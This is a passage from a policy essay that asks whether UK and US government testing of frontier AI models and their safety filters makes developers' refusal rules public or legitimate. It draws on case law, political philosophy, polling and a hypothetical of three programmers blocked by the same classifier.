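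In an older case that the Supreme Court relied on, a state commission blacklisted books but had no power to punish the people who sold them. The sellers' compliance still wasn't voluntary, because they reasonably expected trouble if they ignored the commission. The reported September 2026 request about AISI was similar, because it came from an office that doesn't issue export controls but belongs to an administration that had just used them.

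A legal claim over the September request, however, would probably fall outside *Vullo*, since lending a model to foreign testers doesn't look much like expressing an opinion. The Fable 5 case has some elements of a *Vullo* claim. The White House itself said that officials had threatened export controls weeks before the order, and they had ample power to carry out the threat. But they would say that they wanted to stop a hacking tool, not a point of view, and the courts have yet to settle how far a model's answers count as speech. AISI's tests don't raise a *Vullo* issue, and on the known facts neither does the nuclear classifier, because nobody has reported a threat in either case.

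Under *Vullo*, officials who coerce a company may have broken the law without turning the company into part of the state. Even if officials unlawfully pressured Anthropic in June, it could still be a private company applying a private filter in July.

### The English test of public function

English courts have been more willing to consider what a body does, regardless of who set it up. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Datafin* decision of December 1986. The Panel on Take-overs and Mergers was a private body in the City of London that wrote and enforced a code for company takeovers. It had no statutory powers and no contract with the people it regulated. Datafin, a bidder for a printing company, complained that a rival had broken the code. The Panel rejected the complaint, and Datafin asked the courts to review that decision.

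Sir John Donaldson, who presided, observed that the Panel had no authority *de jure* but immense power *de facto*, the terms Green would later use. The government had chosen to rely on the Panel instead of legislating, and public bodies backed its rulings, so a company that defied it could lose access to the markets. The judges held that courts could review such a body. A body is public if its power comes from a statute and private if people have simply agreed by contract to obey it. In cases between these two, a court should look at the nature of the body's function.

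Datafin then lost, because the Panel had done nothing unlawful. Donaldson also expected courts to correct the Panel's reasoning for future cases rather than overturn a ruling during a bid. A developer or user who won a similar case about a model might therefore get a better rule for later cases.

Courts can review AISI without this test because it is part of a government department. A developer's own threshold would probably fail the test. Users deal with the company under a contract, and its rule governs only its own product, whereas the Takeover Panel ruled on everyone's takeover bids. In December 1992 the Court of Appeal refused to review the Jockey Club, which controlled nearly all of British horse racing, because its power came from agreements and it wasn't part of any government scheme. An AI company that had let AISI test its models would look more like the Jockey Club than the Panel.

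There is also a reasonable argument that the state's involvement makes the companies' rules public. Judges have sometimes asked whether the government would have had to create a public body if the private one didn't exist. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models but then kept relying on voluntary cooperation, somewhat as earlier governments had relied on the Takeover Panel. The argument would be much stronger if the companies set up a joint panel to apply AISI's promised voluntary standards and ministers cited it as a reason not to legislate.

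The nuclear classifier and the Fable 5 settlement are even less likely to come under *Datafin*. Both are arrangements between an American company and American agencies, and English judges don't generally supervise how a foreign government keeps its secrets or controls its exports. A British user blocked by Fable 5's filter could try to sue under consumer or contract law, but the court would then treat the filter as a product feature.

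### Where the lawyers and the political scientists part

Abbott and colleagues treat formal approval as one of the ordinary tools by which a government steers a private body, but under *Blum* a court must disregard it when deciding whether the body's rule is public. Government testing can therefore be a form of governing and still leave the company's rule private in American law.

Both views make sense because they serve different purposes. A judge has to decide whether constitutional duties apply to a particular act and who should answer for it. If every official endorsement were enough to trigger those duties, many private firms would have to hold hearings before making ordinary decisions. A political scientist wants to know how a government gets its way, and can conclude that it does so to some degree. The drawback of this difference is that a government that prefers quiet encouragement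 to law is harder to sue, and *Skinner* and *Brentwood* only partly correct for that.

Whether someone has a constitutional claim also depends on who they are. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't cover searches by US agents of a non-resident foreigner's property abroad, and in 2020 it held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A programmer in Lagos might have no constitutional claim even if he is right that the US government shaped the filter that blocked him, so his lack of a claim wouldn't show that the filter was independent of the state.

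### Whether testing is only a safety inspection

A sceptic could reply that most of this is unnecessary. Governments inspect restaurants, lifts and cars, but inspecting a restaurant doesn't make its menu the state's. By the same reasoning, a company's rule doesn't become public because a government laboratory has tested the model.

*Blum* is good support for the sceptic's view. State inspectors regularly visited every nursing home and reviewed whether each patient still belonged there, which is more than AISI or CAISI has done with most models. Yet the homes' own decisions remained private. So the sceptic is largely right about the 2024 tests. The companies would have had the same thresholds without the institutes, which declined to certify any model. The tests may have made the rules a little more credible, but hardly enough to call them quasi-public.

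These tests differ from restaurant inspections in who writes the standard. A food inspector applies a standard written by a public body, but when AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, it used OpenAI's definition of misuse. A good result from such a test lends official credibility to a private standard, and customers used to ordinary inspections may assume that a public body wrote it. Praise of the kind that Anthropic attributed to CAISI's researchers can also give considerable credibility to a rule that no government wrote.

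Inspectors also don't usually help design what they inspect. In 2025 the institutes' findings led Anthropic to restructure its classifiers, which is fairly close to an inspector pointing out a fault. NNSA went well beyond that when it supplied the indicators for the nuclear filter. The filter depends on a state for much of its content and fits the definition of a quasi-public rule, even if a court would call it private.

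The objection is weakest for Fable 5. New York conceded that its inspections could lead officials to order a patient's transfer, but the Supreme Court did not consider such transfers because nobody in the case had complained of one. Lutnick's order was that kind of official decision. Anthropic wrote the stricter filter that followed and may have decided alone what it would block, but it wrote the filter to get its product back, knowing that the department could take it away again.

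## Whether involvement makes the rules legitimate, and for whom

A state can shape a rule, or even force it on a company, without giving anyone a good reason to accept it. The Commerce Department's power over Claude Fable 5 helps explain why Anthropic widened the model's filter, but not why a programmer in Brazil should accept the result.

The claim that a government test makes people trust a developer's rule (descriptive legitimacy) is easily confused with the claim that the test helps give the developer a right to bind people (normative legitimacy). Surveys and experiments can help assess the first claim, but the second needs an argument.

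### Whether a government test makes people trust a rule

No published survey or experiment seems to have measured whether a test by AISI or CAISI makes people more willing to accept a company's restrictions. The nearest evidence comes from three experiments on certification labels (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Black Boxes*). Some people saw an AI system with a "trustworthy AI" label, and others saw the same kind of system without one. The label raised people's trust in the system and their intention to use it, mostly by making the system seem competent and reliable. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled ones less.

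If government tests work like labels, a mention of AISI in a system card might make developers AISI doesn't test look worse. But the comparison is loose. The first experiment had only 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages, and about two thirds of them lived in Germany. The researchers also didn't vary who issued the label. And a label indicates that a system has met a standard, which AISI refuses to say.

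Who does the testing may matter a good deal. Consumers seem to prefer governments to companies as certifiers of AI. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for private audits of the leading developers, cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to direct testing by the government.

Many people have probably never heard of the institutes that do the testing. Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that only 9% of Australians had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. The Australian institute was very new, so Britain's AISI may be better known, but I doubt it's widely known.

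One American poll comes closer to the question, because the survey company Verasight ran it while Fable 5 was offline. On 18 and 19 June 2026, it asked 1,690 adults whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. An earlier write-up, Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), said that Americans trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic, but left out the 56%. It also reported that Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%, so some of this trust may be in the president rather than in the government's testers.

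The respondents wanted much more than voluntary testing. Four in five would let the federal government block a risky model, and 89% would make companies publish their safety results. British opinion looks similar. In Ada Lovelace Institute polling reported by TechRound, 89% of people supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. AISI has no enforcement powers and works mostly through such partnerships. In an Australian survey described by the University of Queensland (2026), nine in ten people said that a package of safeguards including mandatory safety testing and independent audits would increase their trust.

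These polls show a demand for outside checks, but they don't show that the existing checks satisfy it. Most of their questions are also about the respondents' own government. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that trust in one's own government to regulate AI is highest in Southeast Asia, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. No one knows how a Brazilian or an Indonesian would react to a British or American test.

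In a fairly cheap experiment, researchers could show people the same refusal from a chatbot, tell a random half that AISI had tested the model, and ask everyone whether the company was entitled to refuse. They should also ask whether people think AISI approved the rule behind the refusal. If hearing about the testing made only those who wrongly thought so more likely to say the company was entitled to refuse, the company would be gaining acceptance from a misunderstanding.

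### The argument from expertise

A test could also give people a good reason to follow a rule, even if they don't know about the test. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known account of how this might work, the "service conception" of authority. His puzzle in *The Problem of Authority* is how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to somebody else's. His answer starts from the reasons a person already has. Under his normal justification thesis, which *The Service Conception* restates, an authority has a claim on her if letting it guide her would make her conform better to those reasons than she otherwise would.

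Suppose a hiker wants to avoid avalanches, and the park ranger knows the snow better than she does. She will stay safer by obeying the ranger's closure signs than by judging each slope herself, so a sign gives her a reason to keep off a slope even when it looks fine to her. Raz added a second condition, that getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself. An aunt might choose a better husband for her niece than the niece would, but this doesn't give the aunt authority over whom her niece marries.

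Government testers do quite well on this account when they measure things. Most people have strong reasons not to help anyone build a nuclear weapon, but few could tell which questions about metallurgy are dangerous, whereas the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) can. Similarly, a hospital manager who wants to know whether a model can break into a small network should believe AISI rather than guess.

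The account gives much less support to the choice of threshold. A security consultant in Brazil has a reason not to arm criminals and a reason to protect her clients, and someone has to weigh one against the other. Knowing how often a model completes a simulated attack doesn't make AISI better than her at this weighing, and AISI doesn't claim that it does. Raz thought an authority should base its directives on the reasons that already apply to the people it directs, but the developer, which sets the threshold, also has reasons of its own. Anthropic widened Fable 5's filter partly to get its product back on the market, a reason that doesn't apply to the consultant.

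Raz's kind of authority can also vary from person to person. He thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, because following it wouldn't improve on her own judgment. A virologist could make the same argument when a model refuses to discuss her field.

The developer's best defense is that a filter can't tell a virologist from someone pretending to be one. A real virologist presumably wants attackers stopped, so she has a reason to support a filter that does this, even if it sometimes blocks her by mistake. This is a good argument for some uniform rule. But how much inconvenience she should accept depends on how often the filter is wrong and whether she can get an exemption, so the question of where to set the threshold remains.

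Some philosophers doubt that good results are enough to make a rule legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the authority of a democratic decision can't come only from its tendency to be sound. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* also concludes that the normal justification thesis fails as a test of when a democratic authority is legitimate. If they are right, even a perfectly calibrated threshold might not be fully legitimate, because the people under it had no part in making it.

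### The argument from elected governments

AISI and CAISI could add some of the public accountability that the developers' rules lack. AISI answers to a minister, who answers to Parliament, and CAISI answers to a cabinet secretary appointed by an elected president. Anthropic and OpenAI answer mainly to their boards and investors. Involving the institutes therefore brings in some officials whom voters can eventually remove and legislators can question, as some legislators did in both countries in 2026.

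This is a modest but real gain for British and American voters. But each government answers to one electorate, while the companies apply their rules nearly everywhere. When Peter Kyle took bias out of AISI's remit, British voters could hold it against him, but Nigerians who might have benefited from tests for bias had no such recourse.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), treat this as a general weakness of democracies. A democratic government is supposed to respond to its own people and has little reason to respond to people elsewhere, even when it seriously affects their interests. They also give the example of the World Bank, which has traditionally been very accountable to its biggest donor countries, and more accountability of that kind may entrench the problem.

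This reply relies on what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Taken literally, the principle is far too broad. American interest rates affect Brazilian mortgages, but hardly anyone thinks Brazilians should vote for the Federal Reserve's governors. A narrower version gives a say only to people who are subject to a rule, not to everyone it affects, but it would still cover Brazilians who use Claude.

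But the narrower version leaves out some people who matter. A patient in Recife may never have used an AI model, but a looser rule that helps criminals shut down her hospital would affect her far more than a stricter one would affect a programmer who has to rephrase a question. She might well want a stricter threshold than he does, so giving foreigners a say wouldn't necessarily make the rules looser.

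Buchanan and Keohane don't think a global institution currently needs the participation of everyone it affects to be legitimate, because the world has no way to organize that. I think a weaker demand still applies, which is that people under a rule should be able to learn the reasons for it and have someone consider their objections. Developers and testers could meet this demand without holding elections, for instance by publishing draft thresholds and taking comments from abroad.

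Other governments can regulate any model sold in their country, as the European Union does, so a defender of the current arrangement might argue that they already have a say. But a smaller country that dislikes a threshold can more easily keep a model out than get a different threshold, and keeping Fable 5 out would not help a user who finds it too restrictive.

### The argument from catastrophe

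One argument is that rules meant to prevent engineered pandemics and attacks on hospitals are justified by their benefits, even if nobody voted on them. Everyone benefits if nobody releases a new pathogen, including people who never agreed to the rule that prevented it. Similarly, a bystander may pull a child out of the road without asking the parents first.

The argument is strongest where the harm is enormous and nearly everyone already rejects it. A rule against helping an avowed terrorist design a bomb or grow a biological weapon hardly needs further approval from the public in countries such as Brazil.

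Buchanan and Keohane explain why it doesn't reach much further. When a country decides which side of the road to drive on, nobody much cares which side it is as long as everyone uses the same one. With most other institutions, the parties may agree that they need one, and that any of several would be better than none, yet still disagree about which to have because their interests and moral views differ.

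Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strict rule on hacking help prevents ten serious attacks a year and blocks 1,000 legitimate repairs, while a looser rule prevents eight attacks and blocks 100 repairs. Either rule may be much better than none. The blocked repairs barely affect an American hospital with early access to an unrestricted model, so it prefers the strict rule. A hospital in Manila without such access might prefer the looser one. Both hospitals fear attacks equally, and further testing of the model will not resolve their disagreement.

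Wanting to avoid catastrophe also doesn't settle which catastrophes count. Fraud rarely kills thousands at once, but a country where many families live on small savings could reasonably rank it higher than Britain does. Still, mass-casualty weapons are an understandable place to start.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standards

No single argument settles whether involvement makes the rules legitimate, so a standard that combines several considerations is useful. Buchanan and Keohane proposed one for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which issue rules across borders without a global electorate. Their standard needs some adapting to apply to Anthropic's thresholds, because states created those bodies but not the thresholds.

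Grant and Keohane (2004), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define global governance as "authoritative rule-making with expectations of obedience" and bad consequences for disobedience. A developer that bans users for trying to get round its filter comes fairly close to meeting this definition. AISI and CAISI make no such rules, so an assessment of legitimacy should consider company rules and government involvement together.

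Buchanan and Keohane deliberately set a standard for legitimacy that is lower than full justice. If an institution is legitimate, people have a moral reason to comply with its rules, or at least not to interfere with them, whether or not each rule is a good one. Here that would mean a user shouldn't try to jailbreak a filter even when she thinks a particular block is silly.

Buchanan and Keohane's first requirement is the continuing consent of democratic states, which they treat as presumptively necessary but not sufficient. The American and British governments clearly take part willingly, and the EU has agreed through its own legislation to let developers define unacceptable risk. Brazil and most other democracies have only allowed the products to be sold, which is weak consent. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a weak state doesn't join the WTO fully voluntarily if it would suffer badly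 outside it, and a country that would have to give up the best models if it refused is in a similar position. Chinese open models ease this pressure somewhat by offering an alternative that no American company controls.

The arrangement comfortably passes the next test, minimal moral acceptability. An institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as those to physical security and subsistence, and a chatbot's refusal to write an exploit doesn't violate them. Being able to help a laboratory doesn't oblige a company to do so, even if its refusal could delay a vaccine. Buchanan and Keohane warn against assuming that an institution has a duty to do something merely because it can, which they call "duty dumping".

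Comparative benefit is harder to judge. An institution should provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and wouldn't be too difficult or expensive to switch to. Government testing is better than leaving the companies to themselves, since the testers found flaws that the companies had missed. But it isn't obviously better than the same testing with published criteria and an appeals process for blocked researchers, which would be inexpensive for this industry. A new international regulator might be better still, but nobody could set one up quickly.

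Buchanan and Keohane use "integrity" to mean that an institution does roughly what it claims to do. AISI said in 2023 that it would not designate systems as safe, and it has kept to that. The American record is worse. Ten days after Trump disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department used an older law to require a licence for two models. One episode isn't the "pattern" of disparity that Buchanan and Keohane mean. But they also criticise the IMF for being lenient with countries that have powerful patrons, and four members of Congress raised a similar concern in June when they asked whether the department had held Anthropic's rivals to the same standard.

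Accountability can be divided into three parts: a standard, information about whether someone has met it, and the ability to penalize them if they haven't. AISI has a lot of information but can't impose penalties, and it mostly tests against the companies' standards. In June the Commerce Department could impose very large penalties, but it had published no standard. The European Commission comes closest to having all three, although companies still write much of the standard.

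Openness to revision is the most demanding requirement. Outsiders must be able to challenge both a decision and the terms for judging it, including who judges. AISI's promise of draft standards could partly meet this requirement if AISI takes foreign comments seriously. The National Security Agency's classified threshold can't meet it, because people can't propose a better threshold without knowing the current one. Buchanan and Keohane allow some secrecy, because their presumption in favour of openness is strong but rebuttable. I think the danger of publishing a biological test question rebuts that presumption, but the danger of publishing who qualifies as a trusted partner doesn't.

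They also want an institution to have capable outside critics who can check its information and piece together scattered facts. AI has many such critics. Researchers, campaigners and journalists uncovered most of what the public knows about the June order. But most of the critics with good sources are in Washington and London, so they are more likely to notice problems that affect people there than elsewhere.

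Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let the buyer's mechanic inspect the car. A sensible buyer assumes the worst. Fable 5's developer did allow an inspection, but the public has only the developer's word that the inspectors were extremely impressed. This is better than no inspection, but the public still has reason to ask for the inspectors' report.

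An arrangement has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these tests it passes and the better it does on each. AISI's published cyber tests have a decent claim to be part of a legitimate system, and the classified threshold has a poor one, at least where it affects foreigners. Neither result means people should ignore the rules. Buchanan and Keohane think a flawed institution can deserve support while people try to reform it, particularly if the alternative is grim. A world in which every developer released everything would be a fairly grim alternative.

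### Comfort without control

A more suspicious view of this testing draws on Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, who argued in the 1990s that Britain had come to rely too heavily on audits. Auditors often examined an organisation's own systems of control instead of the work those systems were supposed to control. As a result, people could feel reassured because someone had checked, even if the check changed very little.

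Some of the evidence supports this. In 2024, a trade magazine took a mention of the joint tests to mean that the institutes had checked whether Anthropic met its own standard, when the public had seen no results. The praise that Anthropic attributed to CAISI's researchers was also reassuring but not very informative.

The cases from 2025 are the best reply to Power, because the testing amounted to control. AISI and CAISI attacked the safeguards directly instead of inspecting paperwork, and the companies changed the safeguards as a result, so the old attacks no longer worked.

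However, that control was only over how well a filter blocked what the company had decided to block. Nobody used the tests to check whether the company had decided to block the right things. A member of the public has some grounds for feeling reassured about the filter, but Power's criticism still applies if they also feel reassured about the threshold.

The criticism may fit the newer private audits better, because the White House accord concentrates on internal controls, which Power thought auditors were too fond of examining. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that a favourable audit could help clear a company in a lawsuit. That benefit is legitimate, but it gives the company a reason to want a favourable report as well as a safe model.

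When Power published his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion*, he wrote in The Independent that strict outside checks were necessary and often had to be very demanding. But he complained that they were displacing accountability of a more public, local and face-to-face kind. AISI could hardly meet everyone who uses ChatGPT in person, but a named office that answers complaints about blocked research would be a start. Testing the filter with more rigorous attacks doesn't replace such an office.

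### The same refusal in three countries

Three hypothetical programmers, in Houston, Leeds and Recife, each maintain a local clinic's booking system. The login page crashes when someone types an unusual character, and each programmer asks Claude Fable 5 to find out why. Their requests look a bit like searches for a security flaw, and Fable 5's classifier blocks all three. Each programmer sees the same notice and gets an answer from an older model.

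All three can learn about the same amount. They can read Anthropic's account of the new classifier and AISI's reports on what AI models can do to a network. None can see exactly what the classifier looks for, how CAISI tested it, or what the National Security Agency concluded about the flaw that led to it. Any of them could send a freedom of information request to NIST or to AISI's parent department, since neither country restricts such requests to its own citizens. But the exemptions for security and commercial secrets would probably cover most of what they wanted to know.

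All three can complain to Anthropic, but none has an independent body to appeal to. The programmer in Houston can also write to her member of Congress, who can question the Commerce Department. The programmer in Leeds can write to his MP, who can question the minister responsible for AISI. AISI saw Fable 5 before its release, so the minister might know something useful, but he has said that he won't give a running commentary on AISI's tests. The programmer in Recife can write to her deputy in Brasília, who could ask the foreign ministry to raise the matter in Washington, though that would be an unusual request. Brazil also isn't a member of the international network of institutes, so its officials have no fellow members to contact.

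The three programmers differ most in whom they can vote for. The Houston programmer votes for the president, whose commerce secretary took the model offline and set the terms for its return. The Leeds programmer votes for the people who control the tester, but not for anyone who has changed the rule. The Recife programmer votes for neither. None of them votes for anyone at Anthropic, which set the rule that blocked them.

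The American is therefore hardly better off than the Brazilian when the problem is a crashed login page. She would have an advantage in a dispute large enough to reach Congress, or if her clinic wanted the less restricted Claude Mythos 5, which American institutions regained access to first.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) gives some evidence of what people in these three countries would prefer. In December 2025, the researchers showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This lets the researchers separate the effect of each feature.

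British and American respondents preferred governments to companies, but Brazilians slightly preferred companies. The British and Brazilians preferred international rules to national ones, while Americans showed no clear preference. The programmer in Recife might therefore object less than the other two to a company writing the rule, and more to the company agreeing the terms with the US government alone.

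That is only a guess about an imaginary person, and the respondents' actual preferences weren't very strong. Across all seven countries, the choice between governments and companies mattered about a quarter as much as the choice between safety and innovation. The proposals also concerned AI in the workplace, policing and war, so respondents weren't judging cases like a chatbot refusing to debug a login page.

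### How far the priorities are imported

The suspicion that government involvement mainly spreads British and American priorities to other countries combines several complaints, and the cases support some much better than others.

The objection that a foreign agency helped write the rules is weakest for the gravest weapons. Brazil belongs to the treaties against biological weapons and the spread of nuclear ones, and its constitution allows nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes. A filter that stops people from designing bombs therefore serves Brazil's stated policy, even though the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) wrote the indicators. But Brazil also enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, so a Brazilian engineer might ask innocent questions that look suspicious to NNSA. The filter isn't supposed to flag questions about nuclear energy, but the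 engineer can't check which questions it does flag.

National and global interests also largely coincide in AISI's cyber work. Its warnings and the repairs that follow from its tests are as useful to a bank in Nairobi as to one in London, whether or not anyone at AISI had foreign banks in mind.

It is also unclear whether other countries want laxer rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Brazilians, South Africans and Indians all preferred safety to innovation, though less strongly than the British and the Americans did. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but that result wasn't statistically significant. A general preference for safety doesn't show, however, that people agree about which dangers should take priority.

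The complaint is stronger for hazards that get little attention. AISI no longer lists bias or privacy among its examples of research, and no developer is known to have changed a threshold because of the joint tests of fraud in several languages. But the two governments are not responsible for all of this, because Anthropic had published its first policy on catastrophic risks before AISI existed. Official testing then made the companies' list of hazards look more authoritative and gave the companies expert help with the hazards already on it.

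The evidence is strongest on access. The June order singled out foreigners, American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 first, and in September the White House reportedly wanted American agencies to test new models before AISI did. These decisions were about whom to protect first and had little to do with which dangers are worst. Even Britain, which runs one of the two testing bodies, had to wait with everyone else.
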